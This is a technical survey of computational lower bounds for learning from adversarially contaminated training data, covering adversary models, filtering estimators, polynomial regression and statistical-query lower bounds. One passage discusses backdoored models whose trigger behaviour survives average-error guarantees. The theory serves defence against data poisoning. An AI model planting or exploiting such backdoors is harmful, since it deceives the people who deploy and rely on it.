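# Computational lower bounds for robust learning from contaminated training data

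## Learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted

In statistics and machine-learning theory, robust learning means learning from training data of which some unknown fraction is wrong. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s. The errors may be accidental, such as a curator's mistakes, or they may come from data poisoning, an attack in which somebody plants false examples in a training set to spoil the resulting model. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the learning algorithm chooses the false examples. Even then, a learner with unlimited computing time can often come close to the best accuracy that the data allow. For many problems, however, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can do the same.

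### Learning from clean examples

The usual setting for classification is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Inputs are lists of d numbers drawn from an unknown distribution D, and an unknown target function labels each input +1 or −1. The target belongs to a set of functions called the hypothesis class, which the learner knows. A standard example is the class of halfspaces, or linear classifiers, which assign one label to inputs on one side of a flat boundary and the other label to inputs on the other side. The learner gets n independent labelled examples and returns a hypothesis, a function for labelling new inputs. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D. On clean data, the learner must, with high probability, bring the error below whatever ε the user chooses.

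The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, a sample of size proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε² is enough for every function in the class to simultaneously have an error rate on the sample within ε of its true error rate.

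An algorithm's running time is separate from the number of examples it needs, and the two can differ greatly. Theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of d and 1/ε. Conjunctions, for example, are rules over d yes-or-no attributes, such as "attribute 3 is present and attribute 7 is absent". A conjunction may require, forbid or ignore each attribute, so with d = 100 there are 3^100 of them, about 5 × 10^47. For a finite class and clean data, the bound in the University of Washington's *Binary Classification* lecture notes grows only with the logarithm of that number, so about 2,300 examples are enough for an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

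On clean data, a learner can find a rule that fits those examples without trying every possible rule, which no computer could do. It starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every attribute, then removes each condition that some positive example violates. After one pass, the remaining rule is consistent with all the data. But if an adversary adds just two examples falsely labeled positive, one with every attribute and one with none, the learner removes every condition and is left with a rule that accepts everything. Two bad examples among 2,300 would barely affect an exhaustive search for the rule with the fewest mistakes, but that search would need 3^100 trials.

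### What each adversary may do

Suppose a data set has 100 labelled points in the plane, and a straight line separates the +1 points from the −1 points. The contamination rate η, the fraction of the data that the adversary may corrupt, is 0.05. Ten of the +1 points are copies of a single input x\*, which lies close to the line. A slightly different line would put x\* on the −1 side and keep every other point on the same side as before. The adversary wants the learner to misclassify x\*.

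Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, gives the adversary the least power. Each point is drawn from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution, which the adversary chooses beforehand, with probability η. The adversary can add points but cannot remove clean ones. Of the 100 points, about 95 are clean, including nine or ten copies of x\* labeled +1, and about five come from the adversary. Even if all five are copies of x\* labeled −1, most copies of x\* still have the true label.

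In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, the adversary controls each example independently with probability η. It can replace both the input and the label of an example it controls, and it knows every example delivered so far. The adversary controls about five of the 100 points, but these are selected at random, so x\* loses only half a copy on average. The adversary can add five false copies, which is again too few for a tie.

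Under bounded contamination, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which η fraction to replace. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced this model as "nasty noise", with a binomially distributed number of replacements instead of a fixed one. The literature on unlabelled data calls it strong contamination. Here the adversary can remove five copies of x\* and insert five with the label −1, so the learner receives five copies with each label.

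An adversary restricted to labels can produce the same tie by flipping five labels at x\*. In this setting, called agnostic learning, the inputs still follow D, the labels may be arbitrary, and the learner competes with the best function in the class, whose error on the corrupted distribution is OPT. In the example, the original line disagrees with five of the 100 labels, so the best line has error at most 0.05 on this sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that an agnostic learner has to fit all the data, including the corrupted part, while a robust learner has to fit only the uncorrupted part.

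Huber contamination, malicious noise and bounded contamination give the adversary increasing power, in that order. An adversary who can change only labels is weaker than one with bounded contamination, because it cannot change the inputs. It is not comparable with a Huber adversary, who can add arbitrary points but cannot alter the clean ones.

Stronger adversaries gain two separate powers, knowledge of the sample and the ability to remove clean points. Blanc and Valiant proved that an adversary who sees the clean data before corrupting them is essentially no harder to handle than one who must commit to a strategy in advance. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proof, and *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) relies on the same equivalence, which it states for finite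 domains. The equivalence may require extra samples, and for some tasks a difference in sample size is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) shows such a difference for testing the mean of a distribution.

### Why unlimited computation suffices

A learner with unlimited time can use empirical risk minimisation, which searches the whole class for the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the data it received. Under bounded contamination, a counting argument shows that the chosen function's error is at most about 2η.

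1. The target function agrees with every clean point that survived, so on the 100 received points it makes at most five mistakes, all on planted points.
2. The search returns a function h that does at least as well as the target. So h also makes at most five mistakes on the received points.
3. Nothing controls where those mistakes fall. In the worst case h agrees with all five planted points and errs on five of the 95 surviving clean ones.
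4. The adversary removed five clean points that the learner never saw, and h may be wrong on every one of them.
5. On the original clean sample h therefore makes at most 5 + 5 = 10 mistakes in 100, which is 2η.

The last step goes from the clean sample to the distribution D. This is where the VC dimension comes in: on a large enough clean sample every function in the class has an error rate within ε of its true error, so h does too, however cleverly the adversary steered the choice of h. The total is 2η + ε. (With only 100 points ε would be large; the example is good for the counting and not for the statistics.)

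The same count gives a smaller error for malicious noise. Chance chose which clean points to remove, so the remaining ones are still a fair sample from D, and step 4 is not needed. Five mistakes on 95 clean points make an error of η/(1 − η), or 5.3 per cent. When the adversary only flips labels, h is within about η of the corrupted labels and these are within η of the target, which again gives an error of 2η against the target. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the error measured against the corrupted labels is only about η. Papers differ on which of the two errors they report.

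A learner that must commit to one fixed label per input cannot guarantee an error below 2η. Take x\* with its five +1 copies and five −1 copies. The target might label x\* as +1 and the adversary might have planted the −1 copies, or the reverse, and the data are identical in both cases. Whichever label the hypothesis gives x\*, it is wrong in one of the two cases, and x\* has probability 0.1, which is 2η. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li used a similar argument for malicious noise to conclude that a learner who wants 90 per cent accuracy can tolerate at most about 10 per cent corruption, however long it computes.

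A hypothesis that tosses a coin at x\* avoids this problem, since it errs there only half the time. Blanc proved that such randomised hypotheses can reduce the error under bounded contamination to η + ε if the learner knows D, and to 3η/2 + ε if it must work for every D. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, have since reached η + ε with efficient algorithms for some classes and distributions. These error bounds differ by constant factors. With unlimited computation time, the error is of order η for every class of finite VC dimension.

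### Limits of information and limits of computation

The tie at x\* is an information-theoretic lower bound. Two situations produce the same data, so no algorithm can tell them apart, even with more computing time or more examples of the same kind.

A computational lower bound describes a case where the data determine a good answer that exhaustive search would find, but every polynomial-time algorithm has a larger error or needs many more examples. The information-computation gap is the difference between what can be learned from the data with unlimited computation and what polynomial-time algorithms can learn, or are believed to be able to learn.

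The gap between the best possible error and the best error known to be efficiently achievable is small for estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Even a Huber adversary can force an error of order η. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator that matches this under strong contamination, but it combines medians along exponentially many directions in a linear program and takes time polynomial in 2^d. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024), every method before 2016 either took exponential time or had an error that grew with a power of d. Researchers then found a polynomial-time estimator with an error of order η√log(1/η), and there is evidence that efficient estimators cannot avoid the extra factor, which is about 1.7 at η = 0.05, leaving constants aside. This history is also a warning, because decades without a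 fast algorithm had made the gap look far wider than it was.

A computational lower bound for learning has to rule out fast learners that do not find the best fit in the class, so it does not follow from the running time of exhaustive search. A learner may return a function from outside the class, and it may exploit regularities of D that the worst-case data sets lack. Klivans and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers, finding the best fit to arbitrary data is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a vast family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. That result does not rule out learners that use either alternative.

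Nobody can do that outright at present. If P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then the search for the best fit would itself run in polynomial time (at least for classes whose functions are easy to evaluate), and the 2η argument would yield an efficient learner. An unconditional proof of hardness would therefore settle P versus NP. What exists instead is evidence of several kinds:

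- Matching algorithms are fast methods that reach the very error or sample size at which a proposed barrier begins, and so rule out a higher barrier.
- Lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithm are unconditional but cover only, for example, statistical query algorithms, which work from approximate averages over the data distribution; Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, argue that this takes in most known techniques.
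- Reductions prove that a fast robust learner would give a fast algorithm for some other problem that is believed hard, such as Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations on which much modern cryptography rests.
- Experiments on deep networks test the attacks and defences that people have actually built, and cannot exclude a better defence.

### A defender with the data and a defender with the weights

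The learner in all these models holds the training set, but many people who depend on a model get only the finished weights. They may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. A defender who holds the training set seems better placed, because the corrupted examples make up at most a fraction η of it and the defender can remove suspicious points and retrain. The open question is whether this advantage makes the task computationally easier or leaves it comparably hard to the task with only the weights.

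A lower bound on error does not determine how hard it is to defend against backdoors. A model can meet the 2η guarantee and still have a backdoor, because error is averaged over the distribution D, and inputs with the trigger may almost never occur under D. Conversely, even if no fast algorithm can reduce the error from 3η to 2η, it may still be possible to find the poisoned examples that carry one particular trigger.

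## What efficient algorithms achieve on corrupted data

Computational lower bounds can only rule out errors smaller than those that polynomial-time algorithms already achieve. Known algorithms leave very little room for such bounds when estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. They leave more room in classification, although a result from September 2026 removed part of it.

### Filtering a corrupted Gaussian sample

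When an adversary replaces a fraction η of a sample from a d-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction, throwing out points that lie far from all the others helps little. A typical clean point lies about √d from the mean, so a planted point at that distance looks ordinary. If the adversary puts all its points at that distance in the same direction, the sample average moves by about η√d, which is 5 standard deviations for η = 0.05 and d = 10,000.

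Planted points that move the average also raise the variance. To move the average by 1 with 5 per cent of the points, the adversary has to place them about 20 away from the mean, and the variance in that direction then rises from 1 to about 20. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, built an algorithm on this observation, which they call a filter:

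1. Remove the points that are too far from the rest to belong to a clean sample.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If it differs by less than a constant times η log(1/η), return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would put there, and delete all of them.
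5. Go back to step 2.

Where the older estimator needed exponentially many directions, the filter checks one per round, and finding it takes only a standard matrix computation.

Step 4 also deletes some clean points, so the proof has to show that the planted ones run out first. In the 2016 analysis, each round brings the sample measurably closer to the original clean one, and the filter stops after about d rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a later version that replaces the assumption of Gaussian tails with a stability condition, which is roughly that deleting a small fraction of the clean points cannot change their mean or variance much. This version scores every point so that planted points have at least half of the total score. Deleting points at random in proportion to their scores then removes, on average, at least as many planted points as clean ones.

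The filter returns an average with error of order η√log(1/η), while the best possible error is of order η. The extra factor comes from the tails of the Gaussian. At η = 0.05, about one clean point in twenty lies more than 2 standard deviations from the mean along any given direction. If the adversary places all its points 2 standard deviations from the mean on one side, they are no further out than many clean points. They move the average by 0.1 and raise the variance from 1 to about 1.14. This increase is below the tolerance in step 3, which is η log(1/η) = 0.15 if we ignore its constant, so the filter stops. As η shrinks, the distance at which planted points can go undetected grows like √log(1/η).

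An adversary who can delete clean points can also cause such a shift that way. Cutting off the top 5 per cent of a standard Gaussian lowers its average by 0.11 but its median by only 0.06. When the adversary can both add and delete points, statistical query lower bounds suggest that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the extra factor.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches an error of order η against an adversary who can only add points, which covers Huber contamination. The algorithm examines about log(1/η) directions at once. A clean point may be far out in one direction, but it is very unlikely to be far out in many perpendicular directions together, so the algorithm can safely delete points that are. The remaining added points can then distort the average only within a subspace of about log(1/η) dimensions.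 There, the slow method of checking every direction is fast enough, because a running time exponential in log(1/η) is only polynomial in 1/η. With enough (still polynomial) time, the error comes within a factor of about √2 of the best any algorithm could achieve.

This algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023), all earlier methods that run in time nearly linear in the size of the data had error of order η√log(1/η). When the covariance is also unknown, the 2017 algorithm's running time is polynomial in d but not in 1/η.

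When the covariance is known, computational hardness can account for only a factor of √log(1/η) in the error of the estimated mean, and only if the adversary can delete clean points. The data must also be Gaussian, because the 2017 paper shows that for the broader family of distributions with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, no algorithm can avoid this factor in one dimension, however long it runs.

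### Polynomial regression

Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard on arbitrary data. In 2008 Adam Kalai and co-authors published an algorithm for agnostic learning, where only the labels are corrupted, that avoids this search by fitting a polynomial instead. For a chosen degree ℓ, it finds the polynomial p of that degree with the smallest average value of |p(x) − y| over the labelled examples (x, y). It then picks a threshold t between −1 and 1 and predicts +1 wherever p(x) is at least t. Because p is linear in its coefficients, finding them is a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of coefficients.

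Suppose that every halfspace has a polynomial of degree ℓ that differs from it by at most ε on average over D. The argument for the error is short:

- A wrong label differs from the right one by 2, so the best halfspace differs from the received labels by 2·OPT on average.
- The polynomial close to that halfspace differs from the labels by at most 2·OPT + ε, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well on the sample.
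- If t is drawn at random, the chance of a mistake at x is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The error is therefore at most OPT + ε/2, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

The running time depends on the degree of the polynomial. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and a polynomial needs a high degree to follow the jump closely. For Gaussian inputs, or inputs uniform on the hypercube (all lists of d values ±1), a degree of about 1/ε² is enough. A polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has roughly d^ℓ coefficients, so the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but it grows very fast as ε shrinks. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, and ignore constants. At ε = 0.5, the degree is 4 and the polynomial has 4.6 million coefficients. At ε = 0.1, the degree is 100 and it has about 9 × 10^58 coefficients, more than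 the number of conjunctions an exhaustive search over 100 attributes would have to try. There is evidence that no algorithm can achieve an error of OPT + ε much faster.

### Faster learners with a larger error

If the learner may exceed OPT by more than ε, the running time can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long gave such an algorithm for halfspaces under log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian, with an error of a constant times OPT. It starts with a rough halfspace, refits it using the points in a thin strip around its boundary, and repeats with thinner strips. Amit Daniely later achieved an error of (1 + μ)·OPT + ε for Gaussian inputs, for any fixed μ > 0, although the running time grows quickly as μ shrinks. Polynomial-time algorithms can therefore achieve an error of 1.1·OPT + ε for Gaussian inputs, and the problem can be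 hard only when μ must shrink toward 0.

Refitting in thin strips relies on anti-concentration, meaning that a thin strip never holds much of the probability. This fails on the hypercube, where x₁ + x₂ is exactly 0 for half of all inputs, so even a very thin strip around that boundary holds half the probability. For nearly twenty years, the algorithms for the hypercube took more than polynomial time in 1/ε. Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio published one in 2008, and Anindya De and co-authors published a faster one in 2014. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* gave a polynomial-time algorithm in November 2025. The table compares these algorithms when only the labels are corrupted.

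| Algorithm | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and co-authors, 2008 | OPT + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008 | a fixed power of OPT, plus ε | polynomial in d, exponential in a power of 1/ε |
| De and co-authors, 2014 | 2^−Ω(∛log(1/OPT)) + ε | polynomial in d, times 2^O(log³(1/ε)) |
| *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm*, 2025 | O(OPT^(1/25)) + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |

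The 2025 algorithm first finds the coordinates with the largest influence on the label. It then uses the fact that, for halfspaces on the hypercube, either a few coordinates nearly determine the label or the weights beyond the few heaviest are all of comparable size.

If a few coordinates determine the label, the algorithm can learn their weights from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted labels, and it can use linear programming to look for a perfect fit. Otherwise, the many light coordinates add up to something close to Gaussian noise. The algorithm can estimate the heavy weights against this noise and then fit the light ones, where anti-concentration holds again. Since it is not known in advance which case applies, the algorithm tries both methods and checks which result is better.

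The same method works under bounded contamination, with an error of a fixed power of η, plus ε. The guarantee is very weak because the exponent is so small. Ignoring constants, 5 per cent label noise gives a bound of 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.89, which is worse than guessing. A bound of 10 per cent would require OPT to be 10^−25. The paper notes that it may be possible to improve the 25. The result still shows that the hypercube itself does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, a question that two decades of slower algorithms had left open.

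### Reaching η + ε under bounded contamination

Polynomial regression can fail when the adversary can also change the inputs. The polynomial is close to the target only on average over D, and it can take a very large value at an input planted far from the clean data. A few such points can dominate the fit. Earlier work filtered the inputs before fitting and reached an error of 2η + ε, the best possible for a classifier that gives each input one fixed label. Blanc's randomised classifier reaches η + ε when the learner knows D, but Blanc left open how to find it efficiently.

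For every candidate target c in the class, Blanc's construction computes a certificate, which is a lower bound on the fraction of the data that the adversary must have replaced if c were the true target. In that case, a clean sample would have no labels that disagree with c, and any region F of the input space would contain about the share of points that D assigns to it. If the share of received points that disagree with c or lie in F exceeds F's expected share, the excess must come from replacements. The certificate is the largest such excess over a suitable family of regions.

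The input x\*, which has probability 0.1 and ten copies among 100 points, shows why the regions matter. Suppose η is 0.1, and the adversary removes all ten copies and plants ten correctly labelled points elsewhere. A halfspace that is wrong only at x\* then agrees with every received label. But if F is everything except x\*, F contains all the received points instead of the expected 90 per cent. The certificate is therefore 0.1 for both the true halfspace and the wrong one. A learner that did not know D could not tell that any points were missing.

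Blanc proved that there is a single randomised classifier whose error against every candidate is at most that candidate's certificate plus ε. The adversary replaced at most an η fraction of the data, so the true target's certificate is at most about η. The classifier's error is therefore at most about η + ε, even though the learner never finds out which candidate is true. The classifier is a random mixture of majority votes, each over about 1/ε² functions from the class. The proof shows that such a mixture exists, but its only method for finding one is brute-force search.

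Klivans and colleagues replaced the search with online optimisation, a family of methods for making repeated decisions when the objective changes every round. The algorithm keeps a set of weights on the candidate targets and does the following in each round:

1. It forms a classifier by majority vote over candidates drawn according to the weights. By a lemma of Blanc's, the weighted average of this classifier's error minus the certificates is at most about ε.
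2. It looks for a candidate against which the classifiers so far have exceeded the certificate by the most, and moves some weight to it.

A standard theorem about online optimisation then bounds the average excess over all rounds for every fixed candidate, including the true target. After T rounds this excess is at most about ε plus a term that shrinks like T^(−1/4), so about 1/ε⁴ rounds are enough. The final classifier uses the vote from one round chosen at random.

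Step 2 takes one call to a best-fit oracle, a subroutine that returns the function in the class with the fewest mistakes on given data. A single call to this oracle gives error 2η + ε. Halving the error therefore takes only polynomially more work, and the only possible computational barrier between 2η and η is finding a best fit. The constants are far from practical, since the proof uses about 10^15 rounds at ε = 0.05.

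A second algorithm in the same paper avoids the oracle by using low-degree polynomials in place of the candidate targets and adjusting their coefficients by gradient steps. It filters the data again in every round to keep planted points from producing huge values. The filter looks for a polynomial that is small on average on clean inputs but large on the received ones, then deletes the points where that polynomial is most extreme. The 2016 filter does the same with variance, which is a polynomial of degree 2. Repeated filtering is safe because, after a small initial loss, it deletes no more clean points in total than planted ones.

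This algorithm works for Gaussian and other log-concave inputs and for the hypercube, as long as low-degree polynomials approximate the class in average squared difference. For a single halfspace with Gaussian or uniform hypercube inputs, it takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as polynomial regression when only the labels are corrupted. No earlier efficient algorithm had achieved error below 2η for this problem. For Gaussian inputs, the classifier can be deterministic, because Blanc showed that a randomised classifier can be converted into a deterministic one with nearly the same error whenever no single input has substantial probability.

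### From corrupted labels to corrupted inputs

In the same work, Klivans and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs and for the uniform hypercube, if an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a natural class with corrupted labels, an efficient algorithm can also learn it with corrupted inputs. Earlier lower bounds for these inputs had shown that a statistical query algorithm can learn such a class agnostically in polynomial time only if low-degree polynomials approximate the class in average absolute difference, which is a weaker requirement than approximation in squared difference. Klivans and colleagues proved that this weaker requirement is also enough for efficient learning under bounded contamination.

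The proof replaces the true target with the sign of the approximating polynomial. The two disagree on a small fraction of inputs, which count as extra contamination. Another polynomial then approximates this sign function in squared error.

This last step raises the degree from ℓ to about ℓ²/ε⁴, and the running time from d^O(ℓ) to d^O(ℓ²/ε⁴). At ε = 0.1, a degree of 4 becomes 160,000, ignoring constant factors. The running time is still polynomial in d for fixed ℓ and ε, but with such a large exponent, corrupted inputs could still be much harder in practice. For halfspaces and several other classes, a more direct argument avoids most of this increase. The hypercube half of the result is less secure than the Gaussian half because it uses a bound from a batch of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in 2026, which Klivans and colleagues say they have not verified.

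### The need for clean reference data

Both the filter for Gaussian data and the η + ε learners compare the received data with a description of clean data. The 2016 filter relies on the clean variance being 1 in every direction. The η + ε learners need either D itself or a reference sample, which is a set of unlabelled inputs drawn from D that the adversary has not altered.

The guarantee for the oracle-based algorithm of Klivans and colleagues requires more reference inputs than training examples. The training set must grow like the VC dimension divided by ε², and the reference sample like the VC dimension divided by ε⁴, times a logarithmic factor. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is about 40,000 labelled examples and 60 million reference inputs. The reference inputs are unlabelled, which usually makes them cheaper to collect, but they must also be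 trustworthy. A developer who collects both sets from the same public source can't be sure that they are, because whoever planted inputs in one set could have planted them in the other.

Blanc's algorithm achieves an error of 3η/2 + ε using only the corrupted sample and about 1/ε calls to a best-fit oracle. He also proved that without clean data, no learner can guarantee an error below 3η/2 for every D, even with unlimited training examples and computing time. Learning for every D is much harder without the oracle, because even halfspaces are then believed to be intractable when only the labels are corrupted.

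## Statistical-query lower bounds for estimating a corrupted Gaussian mean

For a Gaussian with unknown mean and known covariance, the filter's error exceeds the best possible error by a factor of order √log(1/η), which is about 2.1 at η = 0.01, ignoring constants. A 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues on statistical query lower bounds provides the main evidence that efficient algorithms cannot remove this factor when the adversary can delete clean points. Their proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms that access the data only through approximate averages.

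### Algorithms that see only averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in 1993. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm gets information about the data only by querying an oracle, without seeing individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function f with values between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns a number within τ of the average of f over the data distribution. The number τ is called the tolerance, and the oracle is usually called STAT(τ). For example, to estimate the fraction of the data whose first coordinate is above 2, the algorithm chooses the function that is 1 on those points and 0 elsewhere. If the true fraction is 0.023 and τ is 0.01, the oracle may return any number from 0.013 to 0.033. Lower-bound proofs assume that it returns the number in this range that is least useful to the algorithm.

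Anyone with samples can simulate the oracle. The average of f over N examples is typically off by about 1/√N, so answering a query with tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples. *Computational Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems* (Diakonikolas, 2018) uses the same conversion. A second oracle, VSTAT(t), comes from *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012). Its error is roughly that of an average over t samples, so it is smaller for rare events than for common ones. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) therefore treats t as a sample size.

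The SQ model covers most methods used for such problems. Diakonikolas and colleagues list spectral methods, methods based on moments and tensors, and local search such as expectation–maximisation. Filtering also fits the model, even though it deletes individual points, because it deletes them by a rule, such as "further than 4 from the average along this direction". An SQ version keeps the rule and estimates averages over the part of the distribution that the rule does not delete, each as a ratio of the answers to two ordinary queries. The lower bound therefore applies to the 2016 filter and to any refinement that works in the same way.

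Exhaustive search is also an SQ algorithm. A learner can go through exponentially many directions and query, for each one, the share of the data on one side of a given point. This finds the mean with error of order η, using close to the minimum number of samples. Averages are therefore enough to estimate the mean this accurately, and the lower bound is on the number of queries an SQ algorithm needs, and so on its running time. Some problems that are hard for SQ algorithms can be solved quickly by other means, such as the method in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021).

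### A corrupted Gaussian with the moments of a clean one

The adversary in the 2017 proof replaces the clean distribution with another within total variation distance η, which is the same as moving up to an η fraction of the probability mass. It chooses the new distribution before any samples are drawn, so it is weaker than an adversary with bounded contamination, and a lower bound against it also holds against the stronger adversary.

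In a one-dimensional example, the clean data come from a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and variance 1, and the adversary wants the learner to believe that the mean is 0. The adversary lowers the density by 0.01875·x between 0 and 2 and raises it by 0.01875·|x| between −2 and 0. This moves a fraction η = 3.75 per cent of the probability from right to left. The new distribution has mean exactly 0, so a learner that uses the average as its estimate makes an error of 0.1, which is 2.7 times η. The average of x² is 1.01, and a slight further adjustment would bring it to 1. The averages of x³ and x⁵ are still about 0.06 and 0.82, whereas both are 0 for a standard Gaussian.

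The general construction also corrects the higher moments, where the i-th moment is the average of xⁱ. Let δ be the true mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave the density unchanged outside an interval from −C to C, with C of order √log(1/δ). Inside the interval they add the only polynomial of degree m that keeps the total probability at 1 and makes the first m moments equal to those of a Gaussian with mean 0. They then have to show that this polynomial is small enough that the density is never negative and the adversary needs no more corruption than it is allowed.

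They write the polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family whose members are mutually orthogonal on an interval, and bound each coefficient. The resulting distribution, called A, has total variation distance at most of order

δ·m² / √log(1/δ)

from the clean Gaussian with mean δ. Setting this equal to η shows how far the adversary can shift the mean unnoticed. For a fixed number of moments, δ can be of order η√log(1/η), which is the filter's error. Matching more moments leaves a smaller shift. When m reaches about log(1/η)^(1/4), the shift has fallen to a constant times η, and no learner could do better than that anyway.

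*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) applies the same polynomial correction on an interval to truncated data, where the learner sees only the Gaussian samples that fall inside an unknown region.

### Hiding the difference in one direction

In one dimension, a histogram would show that this distribution is not Gaussian, and the median would give the mean to within order η. The difficulty arises in d dimensions. For a unit vector v, let P_v be the distribution that is A along v and standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. P_v is within η of a clean Gaussian with mean δv. The learner knows A but not v, and estimating the mean accurately would reveal v. A learner that cannot find v can do no better than guess 0, which gives an error of δ.

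Two natural attacks show why this is hard.

- The learner can compare moments. The first m moments agree with the Gaussian in every direction, so it has to look at products of m + 1 coordinates, and there are about d^(m+1) of these. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, this approach takes roughly d^(m+1) samples and steps if the next moment does differ.
- It can look at the data along random directions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to v, with an inner product of about 1/√d, and what it shows is mostly Gaussian noise.

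The proof must also rule out every other sequence of queries, which it does by measuring how similar two hidden-direction distributions are. The correlation of P_v and P_w relative to the standard Gaussian G is the integral of P_v·P_w/G, minus 1. It is 0 when the two distributions' deviations from G are orthogonal, in which case a function that detects one need not detect the other. The correlation of P_v with itself is χ², the chi-squared divergence of A from the one-dimensional Gaussian.

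Hermite polynomials make the correlation easy to compute. Those of degree 1, 2 and 3 are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and each has average 0 under a standard Gaussian. Any A with finite χ² equals the Gaussian density times a sum of suitably scaled Hermite polynomials with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

1. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of the i-th scaled Hermite polynomial under A. If A has the first m moments of a Gaussian, then a₀ is 1 and a₁ to aₘ are all 0.
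2. The sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients is χ².
3. Viewed along w instead of v, the data are a mixture of the coordinate along v, scaled down by the inner product v·w, and independent Gaussian noise. This multiplies the i-th coefficient by (v·w)ⁱ.
4. The correlation of P_v and P_w is therefore the sum of aᵢ²·(v·w)ⁱ over all i above m, which is at most |v·w|^(m+1)·χ².

When the inner product is 0.1, the sum scales a difference in the first moment by a tenth and a difference in the fourth by a ten-thousandth. Each additional moment the adversary matches removes the largest remaining term.

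### How many directions one query can rule out

Suppose the oracle answers every query with its average under the standard Gaussian. This answer is valid as long as the true average under P_v is within τ of the Gaussian one. From each answer, the learner can therefore rule out only the directions v for which the two averages differ by more than τ.

The number of such directions is small. Take a family of distributions in which every pair has correlation at most γ and each has correlation β with itself, and suppose that a single query f rules out K of them. Each of the K differences exceeds τ, so together they exceed Kτ (after flipping signs where necessary). But f is never larger than 1 in size, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the same sum by the square root of Kβ + K(K − 1)γ. Comparing the two gives

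K < (β − γ) / (τ² − γ).

If τ² is 2γ, one query rules out fewer than β/γ directions, so a learner with s candidates needs roughly sγ/β queries. For given β and γ, the SQ dimension of a learning problem is the largest s for which such a family exists and no single answer is correct for more than a few of its members. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* proved the general form of this bound, and the 2017 paper applies it to the hidden directions.

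The argument counts queries and does not limit the learner's computing time, so the bound would hold even if the learner could solve NP-hard problems between queries. The bound therefore needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that get their information through the oracle.

Random unit vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are 2^Ω(d^c) directions whose pairwise inner products are all at most of order d^(c − 1/2). (The symbol Ω hides a constant factor in a lower bound.) A smaller c gives directions that are closer to perpendicular, but fewer of them.

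Take d = 10,000 and m = 3, and set χ² to 1.

1. Two random directions have an inner product above 0.1 with probability less than 4 × 10⁻²². There is therefore a set of about 70 billion directions in which no pair exceeds 0.1.
2. The correlation of any two of the corresponding distributions is at most 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.
3. The tolerance is the square root of twice this number, about 0.014.
4. Simulating one query with this tolerance takes about 5,000 samples.
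5. A learner limited to such queries needs at least 70 billion × 0.0001, or seven million, of them.

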